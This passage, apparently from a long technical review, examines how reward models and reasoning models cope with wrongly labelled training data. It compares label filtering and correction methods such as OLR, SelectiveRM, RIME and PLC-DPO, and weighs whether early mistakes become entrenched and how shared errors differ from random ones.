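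In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks instead memorized wrong labels faster than correct ones, especially when wrong labels were rare. This held for three optimizers. The networks reached 100% training accuracy long before their test accuracy improved much, a pattern known as grokking. A small-loss filter applied before test accuracy improved would have been more likely to keep wrong labels than correct ones.

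*Reason to Rote* found the opposite order on arithmetic, so the subject matter alone doesn't determine which comes first. A filter depends on the network finding the general rule before it fits the training set. Pretraining makes that more likely for a reward model, but the NoiseBench result is a reason not to assume it when the errors are human.

### Reasoning models trained on wrong answers

The most relevant recent evidence comes from language models learning mathematics by trial and error. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches the stored one. The stored answers serve as the labels, in place of preference pairs, and some of them are wrong.

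The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for a problem from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts match the stored answer, those two get a value of about 1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. The model then becomes more likely to give the matching answer. If all eight attempts match, or none do, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

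A wrong label therefore matters only if the model sometimes gives that answer, because training then rewards the error. Yang and colleagues call such a label *active*. If the model never gives that answer, they call the label *inactive*, and it wastes computing time but doesn't mislead the model.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, on 800 mathematics problems. To create inactive noise, the researchers replaced correct answers with strings the model was unlikely to write. To create active noise, they used wrong answers the model had just produced, updating them as training went on.

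Yang and colleagues counted the most common of the model's attempted answers to a problem as its prediction. At a noise rate of 50%, the model's accuracy rose at a similar pace on correctly and wrongly labelled problems early in training. Under active noise, accuracy passed 60% on both groups and then levelled off, and accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems eventually fell behind. They explain the early rise by the model's shared parameters. Whatever the model learns from a correctly labelled problem also helps it solve similar problems with wrong labels.

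Their method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), uses this period to repair labels. After a warm-up of about five passes, it replaces a stored answer with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of attempts giving the most common answer has been rising, with a fitted slope of more than 0.05 per pass.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has been most common over the whole history of training.

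Suppose the same answer was the most common on five successive passes, and 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 of the eight attempts gave it. The fitted slope is 0.0875, so OLR adopts the answer as the label. If an answer stayed at six attempts out of eight, its slope would be zero and OLR would keep the original label. OLR repeats the test as training continues, so a replacement isn't permanent.

Among the problems that passed the test, the most common answer was correct more than 90% of the time, approaching 100%. Dropping either of the two conditions reduced this accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

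The next table compares OLR with other methods at 50% noise. "Maths" is the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, and "other" is the average on three tests of science and general reasoning. Before training, the model scored 24.8 on maths and 27.7 on the other tests.

| Method | Maths, active noise | Other, active noise | Maths, inactive noise | Other, inactive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
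| Ordinary GRPO | 35.5 | 49.1 | 36.1 | 57.2 |
| Confidence penalty | 36.6 | 56.2 | 38.1 | 58.4 |
| Label smoothing | 35.1 | 42.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1 | 22.9 | 36.6 | 51.6 |
| Random selection | 34.8 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| OLR | 41.9 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 61.0 |

OLR's gains on maths, 6.4 points with active noise and 8.8 with inactive noise, are good evidence that a partly trained model can correct labels usefully, but they are close to a best case. With active noise, scores ranged from 35.4 to 37.4 at five other slope thresholds and from 36.3 to 37.1 at three other warm-up lengths, and most of these barely beat ordinary training. The gain was 1.7 points at 30% noise and 2.2 at 70%. On a larger Qwen model, it was 1.2 points with active noise and 0.3 with inactive noise. On a Llama model, it was 1.1 and 0.7 respectively. Training on 4,000 problems instead of 800 gave more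 encouraging gains of 3.6 and 5.6 points.

Yang and colleagues also tested five methods that ignore the stored answers. Rewarding the model's most common answer worked better than rewarding its confidence. TTRL, which rewards agreement with the most common answer, scored 36.9 on maths, slightly better than ordinary training with half the labels wrong. Co-Reward, which rewards consistent answers, scored 36.6. The other three methods reward the model for being confident, and they left it worse than before training, with scores of 20.6 for Self-Certainty, 17.3 for token-level entropy and 18.6 for sentence-level entropy.

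### The small-loss rule made the model worse

Small-loss selection, the method this argument is meant to justify, scored only 18.1 on maths under active noise, compared with 34.8 for choosing problems at random and 24.8 for the untrained model. Yang and colleagues took their version from *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021), which explains theoretically why the rule works in classification.

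Yang and colleagues argue that a low loss means something different here, because the loss is zero when all the attempts at a problem match the stored answer or when none do. Small-loss selection therefore tends to pick problems the model can't learn from, whether or not their labels are correct.

This probably explains part of the result, but not why the model got worse. Training on problems that teach the model nothing should leave its score near the starting point of 24.8, but the score fell to 18.1, which looks more like the results of methods that reward confidence. Small-loss selection also did little harm with inactive noise, where it scored 36.6 against 38.0 for random selection. The collapse occurred only when the wrong labels were answers the model already gave. That fits confirmation bias, although Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

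Their own explanation applies less directly to reward models. With a preference pair, a low loss does mean that the model's ranking matches the label, and there is no group of attempts whose rewards can cancel out. A milder version of the problem remains, because the model learns little from labels it already fits. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of small-loss selection in image classification. They argue that it favours easy examples, which slows learning, and that the selected examples may be too similar for the model to work well on new cases.

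### A theorem that starts with the right answer ahead

Yang and colleagues support the early-learning account with a theorem about wrongly labelled problems. It follows the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the right answer and the probability of the wrong label. Let ρ be the noise rate, and let G_c and G_n be the average strengths of the updates from correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Let γ measure how much learning the right answer to one problem helps with another. On average, the log-ratio moves at a rate proportional to

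γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

The right answer gains ground as long as ρ is below γG_c / (γG_c + G_n), and above that limit the wrong answers take over. If the two kinds of update are equally strong, the limit is 50% when γ = 1, 33% when γ = 0.5 and 20% when γ = 0.25. Whether early learning favors the right answer therefore depends on how well learning from one problem carries over to another, as well as on the noise rate.

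The theorem also assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong label, which is false in the case of an early mistake. Yang and colleagues cite as evidence for the assumption that the model is right more often on correctly labelled problems than on wrongly labelled ones, but this is a different comparison.

A bad start can do more than delay learning. The rate above doesn't include the starting probabilities, but the strength of the updates depends on what the model can already do. If it gives the right answer 5% of the time, all eight attempts will be wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The model then learns nothing about two times out of three, even when the label is correct. The study sets aside problems that the model can never solve, since training can't help with them without outside knowledge.

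The guarantee for OLR has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues show that the most common answer becomes more reliable as the number of attempts grows, provided the right answer is the most probable one. If a wrong answer is the most probable, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick it. OLR's slope condition offers some protection because it leaves the label alone when the model has given the same wrong answer every time, but it doesn't protect against a wrong answer that is still becoming more common.

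### A reward model that leaves out inconsistent labels

SelectiveRM (Pan et al., ICML 2026) applies the early-learning idea to reward modelling. It is the filter mentioned earlier that compares labels with the model's scores for similar texts. In these experiments, each label rates a single response as good or bad instead of comparing two responses.

The method first uses a frozen language model to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. It then calculates the cost of matching the label on text i with the model's prediction for text j:

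cost = squared distance between texts i and j + loss of prediction j on label i

Optimal transport matches labels to predictions with the smallest total mismatch, and each prediction can take only one label's worth of matching. SelectiveRM uses a partial version that leaves some labels unmatched, in a proportion equal to the estimated share of wrong labels. The unmatched labels have no effect on the model's current update, and the method repeats the matching as the model changes.

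Suppose a response is labeled "good" but the model gives this a probability of only 0.1. The loss is 2.30, so a plain small-loss filter would probably drop the label. Suppose the model also gives a similar response, at a squared distance of 0.2, a 0.8 probability of being good. Matching the label to that prediction instead gives a loss of 0.22 plus the squared distance of 0.2, or 0.42 in total, so the label is likely to survive.

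Keeping this label does little to correct the mistake, however. SelectiveRM trains each prediction on the label matched to it, so this label strengthens the already correct prediction for the similar response. The prediction of 0.1 improves only indirectly, through the parameters the two predictions share. If the model is also wrong about all the similar responses, the label has no close match and is among the first that SelectiveRM discards.

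Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets after flipping 20% of the training labels. The table shows the mean squared error on clean test data (lower is better). ILDE, a method that softens the labels instead of dropping them, was the strongest competitor overall.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
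| SelectiveRM without text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without dropping labels | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Dropping labels accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training, and consulting similar texts adds a little more. The better reward models also produced somewhat safer policies. Pan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with each reward model and measured its safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It scored 0.745 with SelectiveRM and 0.727 with the ordinary reward model. On a test of toxic content, its safety scores were 0.268 with SelectiveRM and 0.217 with the ordinary reward model.

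These results show that a reward model can identify randomly flipped labels well enough that dropping them helps. They are less informative about systematic mistakes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels fit the surrounding data better than wrong ones, and that this assumption could fail if the noise resembles a genuine pattern. Their main theoretical guarantee also covers only the labels that the method keeps, so a filter that discarded every label on one kind of response could satisfy it even if the model remained wrong about those responses.

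The early model also had a favourable starting point. In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues trained only a small network from scratch, on top of frozen features from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a reward model that had already learned from human preferences to tell good responses from bad ones.

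## Does a bad start get locked in?

SelectiveRM started from features that already separated good responses from bad ones. Many reward models start with features that separate them less well, and a filter that relies on a barely trained model could entrench whatever that model learns first. Two papers describe this risk and add protections against it. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots from noisy comparisons, starting with a pre-trained reward model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrected labels while training language models, but only after a warm-up period. Both papers also report results without these protections.

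### A threshold that assumes the model is right

In most of the RIME experiments, a program picks the better of two short clips of a robot's behaviour using the task's true reward, then reverses its choice with a fixed probability. RIME's filter has two cut-offs for a label's loss. It drops labels that fall between them and flips labels above the upper one.

The lower cut-off comes from a theorem. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives the right answer a probability of at least e^−ρ on every pair, which leaves at most 1 − e^−ρ for the wrong answer. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least

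−ln(1 − e^−ρ) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

where the approximation holds for small ρ. If ρ is 0.1, every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35, and any cut-off between 0.1 and 2.35 separates the two groups perfectly.

This works only if the model already ranks the pairs correctly. At ρ = ln 2 (about 0.69), the bound equals ρ, so the gap is zero. In the hundred-pair example, the correct labels had a loss of 3.00, so the theorem guarantees only that wrong labels have a loss of at least 0.05. That guarantee holds but is useless in this example because the correct labels have the high losses.

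RIME also can't measure ρ directly, since it doesn't know which labels are correct. It uses the highest loss among the labels that it kept or flipped at the previous update. To allow for unfamiliar behaviour, it then adds a margin equal to the standard deviation of the losses, multiplied by a factor that falls from 3 to 1 during training:

cut-off = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + factor × standard deviation

A moving cut-off can undo some mistakes. Suppose a filter has kept only the 20 wrong labels in the hundred-pair example, each with a loss of 0.05. Setting ρ to 0.05 brings the first two terms to about 3.00, and the margin raises the cut-off further, so the 80 correct labels return. But they don't return if the dataset also contains pairs on which the model is less certain, because ρ is the highest loss among all the surviving labels.

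In practice the cut-off settled much lower. On Walker, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, it ended at 0.972, so RIME dropped labels the model gave a probability below 0.38. On Button Press, where a robot arm pushes a button, it ended at 0.711, or a probability of 0.49. A corrective label with a loss of 3.00 would stay excluded on both tasks. By the formula, a cut-off of 0.711 requires ρ to be at least 0.69, which leaves essentially no gap between correct and wrong labels. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the filter works on Button Press, and the explanation has to be the empirical one, that networks tend to fit correct labels first.

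RIME's upper cut-off is 3 ln 10, or about 6.91, so it flips a label when the model gives that label a probability below 0.001. A small reward error that recurs at every step can be enough to trigger a flip, because the model scores a clip by adding up the rewards for its 50 steps. On a reward scale from −1 to 1, an average difference of 0.14 per step between two clips produces a gap of 7, which gives the lower-scoring clip a 0.0009 probability of being preferred.

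### Starting from a pre-trained reward model

RIME builds on PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm in which the robot explores before it receives any feedback, earning a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. PEBBLE keeps the resulting policy but starts the reward model from random weights. RIME trains the reward model during exploration to predict the exploration reward. Cheng and colleagues argue that wrong selections accumulate in methods that filter labels, and that a better start makes the early selections more accurate.

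The exploration reward measures novelty, not progress at walking, so this start doesn't teach the model which clip a person would prefer. It could help with filtering only indirectly, for example because the network may already have learned to distinguish between states.

The next table gives the average score and standard deviation over five runs. Walker scores are total rewards, and Button Press scores are success rates in percent. With error-free labels, RIME reaches 959 on Walker. "Filter" covers both dropping and flipping.

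| Method | Walker, 10% noise | Walker, 30% noise | Button Press, 10% noise | Button Press, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| Pre-trained start only | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| Filter only | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| Both | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

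On Walker at 10% noise, the filter alone scored 61 points lower than no protection, as would be expected if it entrenched early mistakes. However, that gap is much smaller than the spread between runs and could easily be chance. Adding the pre-trained start to the filter raised the score by 221 points at 10% noise and 284 at 30%.

On Button Press, however, the filter helped even without a good start. The reward model started from random weights, and at 30% noise the filter alone raised the success rate from 22.0% to 64.7%.

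The gains on Walker also have another possible explanation. When the robot moves from exploration to learning from feedback, PEBBLE discards its estimates of long-term reward, and performance drops sharply if the labels are noisy. RIME pre-trains its reward model, so it can keep those estimates, and the drop is smaller. Keeping them would help even if the filter had no early mistakes to entrench.

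The row with only the pre-trained start has no filter, so it helps separate the two explanations. On Walker at 30% noise, the start alone adds 52 points and the filter alone adds 26, but together they add 310. The start seems to make the filter more effective, as Cheng and colleagues claim. But the evidence is weak, because the 232 points beyond the sum of the separate gains have a standard error of about 142 if we treat the runs as independent. On Button Press at 30% noise, the extra gain is 12 points, with a standard error of about 20.

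Even a clear interaction wouldn't prove that the filter had been locking mistakes in, because a better reward model might sort labels more accurately throughout training. The ablation compares final scores and doesn't track whether the filter removed the labels that would have corrected a particular mistake.

The filter did worse when Cheng and colleagues replaced its moving cut-off with each of five fixed ones, from 0.5 to 1.3. On Walker at 30% noise, four of the five scored below the 431 reached without protection, and the strictest, 0.5, scored 98. Entrenchment isn't the only possible explanation. A completely undecided model gives every label a loss of 0.69, so a cut-off of 0.5 would leave it with nothing to learn from. On Button Press, all five fixed cut-offs did better than no protection.

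Delaying the filtering of labels may be an alternative to starting with a pre-trained reward model. Cheng and colleagues also tested ADT, an earlier method that drops no labels at first and gradually increases the share it drops, up to the 30% with the highest losses. Combined with PEBBLE, which has no pre-trained reward model, ADT scored 572 on Walker at 30% noise. This was higher than the score for RIME's filter without its pre-trained start, although the spread of 247 makes the comparison uncertain.

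A later replication, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), didn't reproduce RIME's large advantage on Walker. It tested both algorithms with settings based on RIME's. On Walker with 30% random noise, the full RIME method scored 363 and PEBBLE scored 535, with standard deviations of 177 and 281 over five runs. RIME did much better than PEBBLE on Button Press and on Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, where it scored 313 against 130. These results support the claim that filtering can help, but the replication didn't repeat the test of the pre-trained start.

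On Walker at 40% noise, increasing RIME's labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised its score only from 498 to 555. An entrenched mistake would produce this pattern, because the filter would reject the new corrections too. Random noise could also produce it. By the bound for rDPO, 40% noise calls for 25 times as much data as no noise, so ten times as many labels may not have been enough.

### How a mistaken reward affects the next questions

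RIME collects labels throughout training, which gives mistakes another way to persist. In each round, it selects pairs of clips from the robot's stored behaviour and collects a label for each. It filters the labels, updates the reward model and uses the updated model to rescore all the stored behaviour. The robot then trains on those scores, and its new behaviour supplies clips for later rounds.

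Suppose the reward model wrongly gives low scores to an upright posture. The robot learns to stay down, so fewer new clips show it standing, and people have fewer chances to say that standing is better. Switching off the filter wouldn't restore the missing corrective labels, because nobody was asked for them.

The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If the model gives crouching too high a score, the robot crouches more often, so people see it in many clips and can reject it. This correction fails if the filter treats their rejections as noise.

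RIME has some protection against never requesting the comparisons needed to correct a mistake. Its stored behaviour includes examples from the exploration period, so later comparisons can still show things the robot has stopped doing. It also selects the pairs on which its three reward networks disagree most. This helps when only one network is wrong, but not when all three agree because they have learned the same mistake.

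Small reward errors can also greatly affect the robot's choices, because the robot adds up rewards over a long future. Cheng and colleagues prove that an average reward error of δ can make the estimated long-term value wrong by up to δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. They set γ to 0.99, so the worst-case error in that value is 100 times δ.

PLC-DPO avoids this loop because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. A mistaken policy can change how much each label counts, but not which comparisons are in the data.

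### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO starts from DPO's margin for each pair, which is the labelled winner's reward minus the loser's. PLC-DPO then expresses it relative to the other margins seen recently:

z = (margin − running average) / running standard deviation

A high z counts as evidence that the label is clean and a low z as evidence that it is flipped. A z near zero counts as evidence for a tie, meaning that the pair says little about which response is better. With the default settings, the three scores are

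- clean: z / 0.55
- flip: −z / 0.55
- tie: −|z| / 1.15

plus a constant for each that reflects its assumed starting weight. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the starting weights are equal, a pair one standard deviation below average gets a clean weight of 0.02, a flip weight of 0.91 and a tie weight of 0.06.

The clean part of the loss is the ordinary DPO loss, and the flip part is the same loss with the label reversed. The tie part pulls the margin towards zero, whichever response is ahead. The three weights are held fixed during each update, so the policy can't reduce its loss by reclassifying the pair.

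Two safeguards limit these corrections. During the warm-up, the first 7% of training, PLC-DPO is the same as DPO. After that, the strength of the correction rises towards a maximum of 0.85. A confidence gate multiplies this strength by a number that is 0 when the three weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. The gate is about 0.90 for the pair above, so at full strength the corrected loss gets 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.76 of the total weight and the ordinary DPO loss gets the other 0.24.

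Suppose the label on that pair is correct, and let p be the probability that the policy gives to the labelled winner. For p below one half, the loss gives a net push of about 0.30 − p towards that winner. At p = 0.45, the push is −0.15, whereas ordinary DPO would give 0.55, so the label makes a mild mistake worse. At p = 0.05, the push is +0.25, so the label reduces a severe mistake. As long as z stays at −1, the policy moves towards p = 0.30. It still ranks the responses the wrong way round, but it doesn't become certain of the mistake, whereas under plain flipping it would.

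The example also shows why the warm-up might matter. The routing depends on how a pair's margin compares with those of other pairs, not on its absolute size. Early in training, nearly all margins are close to zero, so dividing by their standard deviation can make small accidental differences look like strong evidence. PLC-DPO sets a minimum for that standard deviation, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

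Unlike in RIME, a bad start in DPO means mistakes that the policy picks up or strengthens during early training. The policy normally begins as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero at first. If the starting model already favours long answers, that preference doesn't count as evidence against a label.

### Taking the safeguards away

Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn while training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared each version's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO, using a Skywork reward model as the judge. A score of 50 means the version matched DPO.

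| Version | Average win rate over DPO |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 58.97 |
| Without the tie option | 57.56 |
| Down-weighting uncertain pairs only | 53.42 |
| Without flipping | 51.62 |
| Without warm-up or gate | 48.93 |

Flipping labels accounts for most of the improvement, but flipping without the two safeguards leaves the model slightly worse than DPO. This is consistent with early mistakes getting locked in, but also with a simpler explanation, that the early corrections are poor and do some damage before the policy stops making them. Telling these apart would require checking whether the labels that PLC-DPO wrongly flipped at the start of training were still being flipped at the end.

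The size of the effect is also uncertain. Cho and colleagues trained each version only once, and their average covers just four of the paper's seven test sets, chosen because they showed the clearest trend. On two of the other three, MT-Bench and HH-RLHF, even the full method lost to DPO, with win rates of 42.50% and 45.78%.

Removing only the warm-up did much less harm to a larger model. Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five different warm-up lengths and averaged its win rates on three test sets.

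| Share of training used for warm-up | Average win rate over DPO |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57.9 |
| 3% | 61.6 |
| 7% (default) | 58.3 |
| 15% | 64.4 |
| 30% | 59.1 |

There is no steady trend, and the model without a warm-up still beats DPO comfortably. That model kept the gate, and its correction strength presumably still rose gradually. Larger models may also produce more reliable margins, as Cho and colleagues suggest. Because the smaller model lost both safeguards at once, it is unclear from these two experiments whether the loss of the gate, the loss of both safeguards together, or model size explains the different results.

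### Do the corrections confirm themselves?

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that early errors could reinforce themselves, because the routing depends on the current policy. To check, they reversed 20% of the training labels and measured how well the flip weight identified the reversed ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label gets a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unmodified one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

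The result was 0.731, which is much better than guessing, but in about 27% of comparisons between a reversed label and an unmodified one, the unmodified label looked more suspicious. The average flip weight was 0.473 on reversed labels and 0.197 on the rest.

They then extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. If early wrong corrections had been building on one another, a longer delay should have made later corrections noticeably more accurate, but AUROC only rose from 0.731 to 0.734. The average win rate rose from 71.0 to 73.6, a modest gain given how much scores varied between random seeds in another of the paper's experiments. So with these random errors, the default warm-up seemed to leave little early damage for a longer one to prevent. One reason is that PLC-DPO applies only 1.9% of its total correction in the first fifth of training.

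In another check, on 8,000 held-out pairs with no added noise, the flip weight predicted where a separately trained reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. This is useful outside evidence, because a policy that only reinforced its own mistakes would be unlikely to match another model's judgments. However, the reward model belongs to the same Skywork family as the judge, so any bias they share could improve both this result and the win rates. Cho and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge, and it too preferred the larger PLC-DPO model's answers to DPO's, with win rates of 56.75 on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.25 on Vicuna.

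The flip weight performed much worse when Cho and colleagues planted the errors on hard pairs. With 5% of labels reversed, AUROC was only 0.293, worse than guessing. The planted errors had an average flip weight of 0.074, compared with 0.275 for the other labels, so PLC-DPO treated the errors as more likely to be correct. AUROC rose to 0.493 at 20% noise and 0.592 at 30%. The policy may have learned the wrong labels early and then treated them as clean, or what it learned from other pairs may have favoured the wrong answers on these. Cho and colleagues caution that the unmodified labels contain natural errors too, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the corrections.

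They acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors. A warm-up doesn't address this, because it only delays the use of the margin. If ordinary training strengthens the shared errors during the warm-up, they will be more entrenched in the policy when the corrections begin.

### Planting a bad start on purpose

Neither ablation gives the model a known mistake and then tracks it. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) started from a known mistake, but without a filter. They calculated a robot's reward by adding a fixed starting reward to a correction that a network learns from preferences. The usual starting reward encouraged the robot arm to approach an object and move it to a target. In one test, they reversed this reward to favour moving away.

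A robot trained on the reversed reward alone failed to learn the task, but one trained with preference labels to correct the reward reached a 100% success rate. Cao and colleagues explain that the network learned to associate low values of the starting reward with preferred behaviour, and so inverted it. This was a favourable case because the mistake was a simple reversal and the network received the starting reward as an input. The result still supports the calculation for the hundred pairs, where ordinary training corrected a confident mistake. A small-loss filter might have discarded many of the labels that made this recovery possible.

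However, ordinary training doesn't always recover from a bad start. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that trained too heavily on their first interactions and never recovered. The data they collected later were good enough to learn from, but the agents could no longer make use of them. These agents had no label filter, so when a self-filtering model stays wrong, the filter is only one possible cause.

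The closest test of a filter comes from the replication of RIME, in which Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to the pairs where the model's prediction was closest to the wrong answer. Where the model was already mistaken, the wrong label confirmed its mistake, and the low loss helped that label pass the filter. The table compares RIME's average total rewards under this noise and under random noise, both at 30%.

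| Task | Random errors | Errors that match the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 550 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 408 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 85 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 714 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 814 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 87 |

Matching errors did more damage on five of the six tasks, although the Sweep Into scores varied enormously between runs. They did less damage on Walker, possibly because once a model ranks most pairs correctly, the wrong answers closest to its predictions are on near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm.

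These results show how vulnerable RIME is to labels that agree with its mistakes, but not how much the filter contributes to that vulnerability. The simulated annotator had already replaced the corrective labels, so the filter had fewer of them to remove. Li and colleagues also didn't report PEBBLE's scores under this kind of noise, and an unfiltered model might have done just as badly.

A direct test would be to give a reward model a known mistake about one kind of pair, then train two copies of it on the same mostly correct labels, one with the filter and one without. If only the unfiltered copy recovered, the filter would have entrenched the mistake. If the filtered copy also recovered, but more slowly, the filter would only have delayed the correction. For online methods, the copies would also need to be given the same clips, or a difference in the robots' behaviour could be mistaken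 for an effect of the filter.

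## Are the mistakes scattered or shared?

Two datasets that each have 30% of their labels wrong can do very different amounts of damage. On most tasks, RIME did far worse when the wrong labels matched the model's predictions than when they were random. One reason to expect such differences is that all the labels update the same parameters. Unrelated errors push those parameters in different directions and largely cancel, while errors that follow one rule, such as a preference for the longer answer, push in the same direction and add up.

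Suppose 200 labels out of 1,000 are wrong. Each correct label pushes the model one unit towards the correct ranking. Each wrong label pushes it one unit back and one unit sideways, towards some irrelevant rule. The net forward push is 800 − 200 = 600. If the sideways pushes point in unrelated directions, they sum to about √200 ≈ 14, or 2% of the forward push. If they all point towards the same rule, such as "longer is better", they sum to 200, or 33%. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the unrelated pushes fall to less than 1% of the forward push, but the shared ones stay at 33%.

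### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Wilson, Huang and Huang measured these pushes in language models learning mathematics (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026). They used GRPO, the same algorithm as in the study of wrong stored answers, with 16 attempts at each problem. One version rewarded attempts that matched the true answer, while the other rewarded attempts that matched the model's most common answer, as TTRL does.

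The two rewards differ only on problems where the majority answer is wrong. On those problems, the vote rewards the mistake and penalises any correct attempts, much as flipping does to a corrective label. Wilson and colleagues split the effect on a whole batch into two parts:

update from votes = (1 − β) × update from true labels + sideways part

The number β is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the true update that the votes fail to deliver. *Misdirection*, or R, is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the true update. The agreement in direction between the two updates is their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones:

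cosine = (1 − β) / √[(1 − β)² + R²]

Shrinkage below 1 acts like a smaller learning rate, while misdirection changes what the model learns. In the example with 1,000 labels, shrinkage (β) is 0.4 whether or not the errors share a rule, but misdirection (R) is 0.014 for unrelated errors and 0.2 for shared ones.

Wilson and colleagues prove that

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

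Here B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority answer. For a single problem, s_e is the typical size of the sideways error and s_g is the typical size of the true update. For a pair of problems, ρ_e is the average alignment between their errors and ρ_g is the average alignment between their true updates.

With ε = 0.2, equal sizes and ρ_g = 0.02, R falls from 0.18 with 256 problems to 0.05 with 4,096 if the errors are unaligned. If the errors are as aligned as the true updates, R falls only from 0.26 to 0.20 over the same range, and it stays at or above 0.20 however large the batch. The error rate affects the size of R, but misdirection approaches zero in large batches only if the errors are unaligned.

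The errors were almost completely unaligned across problems. In one Qwen model before training, updates from the true labels on different problems had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors introduced by voting had an average cosine of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. After correcting for chance differences in which problems were in the batch, the vote and the true labels gave updates in the same direction, within sampling error, on all five models tested.

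A wrong vote also has little influence on its own problem. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82% of them.

### The same error rate, with and without a rule

Votes and true labels differ in more than one way, so Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the true rewards directly. They flipped rewards at random in one condition, and in the other they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. The table gives the estimated cosine between each condition's update and the true update, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

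| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| about 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| about 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips shortened the step without changing its direction. On average, they multiply the true update by 1 − 2ε, so 20% random flips leave 60% of it. The length rule removed most of the agreement with the true direction at 20% and turned the update against it at 31%. Misdirection alone can't make the cosine negative, so by the formula β must have exceeded 1, meaning the errors more than cancelled the true update.

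Shared errors aren't always so destructive. Wilson and colleagues also scored the responses with an off-the-shelf reward model. Its errors were even more aligned than those from the length rule, but the cosine was 0.982, which is measurably below 1 but much better than the length rule's 0.287. The strength and direction of a shared error therefore matter as well as its consistency.

### Repairs and losses during training

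Because a good first step doesn't guarantee a good result after many steps, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with each reward. They tested both resulting models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, almost none of which were in the training data.

Training on votes repaired some mistakes. Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these (19.7%) had a right one after 20 steps. Resampling alone would produce 7.3%. Only 3 of the 68 majority answers that started right became wrong. The model wasn't training on these problems, so the repairs must have come from what it learned on others.

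On the training problems, however, the model trained on votes put growing weight on its wrong answers. The gap between its reward and its actual accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.15, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run with true labels. On the full test set, the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 0.747 to 0.845 with true labels but only to 0.772 with votes. The difference was much smaller for single attempts, which improved by 26.2 percentage points with true labels and 23.7 with votes.

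Doubling the batch didn't close the gap, although larger batches should have helped if ordinary misdirection was the cause. A small shared error may have built up over time instead. Errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true updates. Over nine steps, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated.

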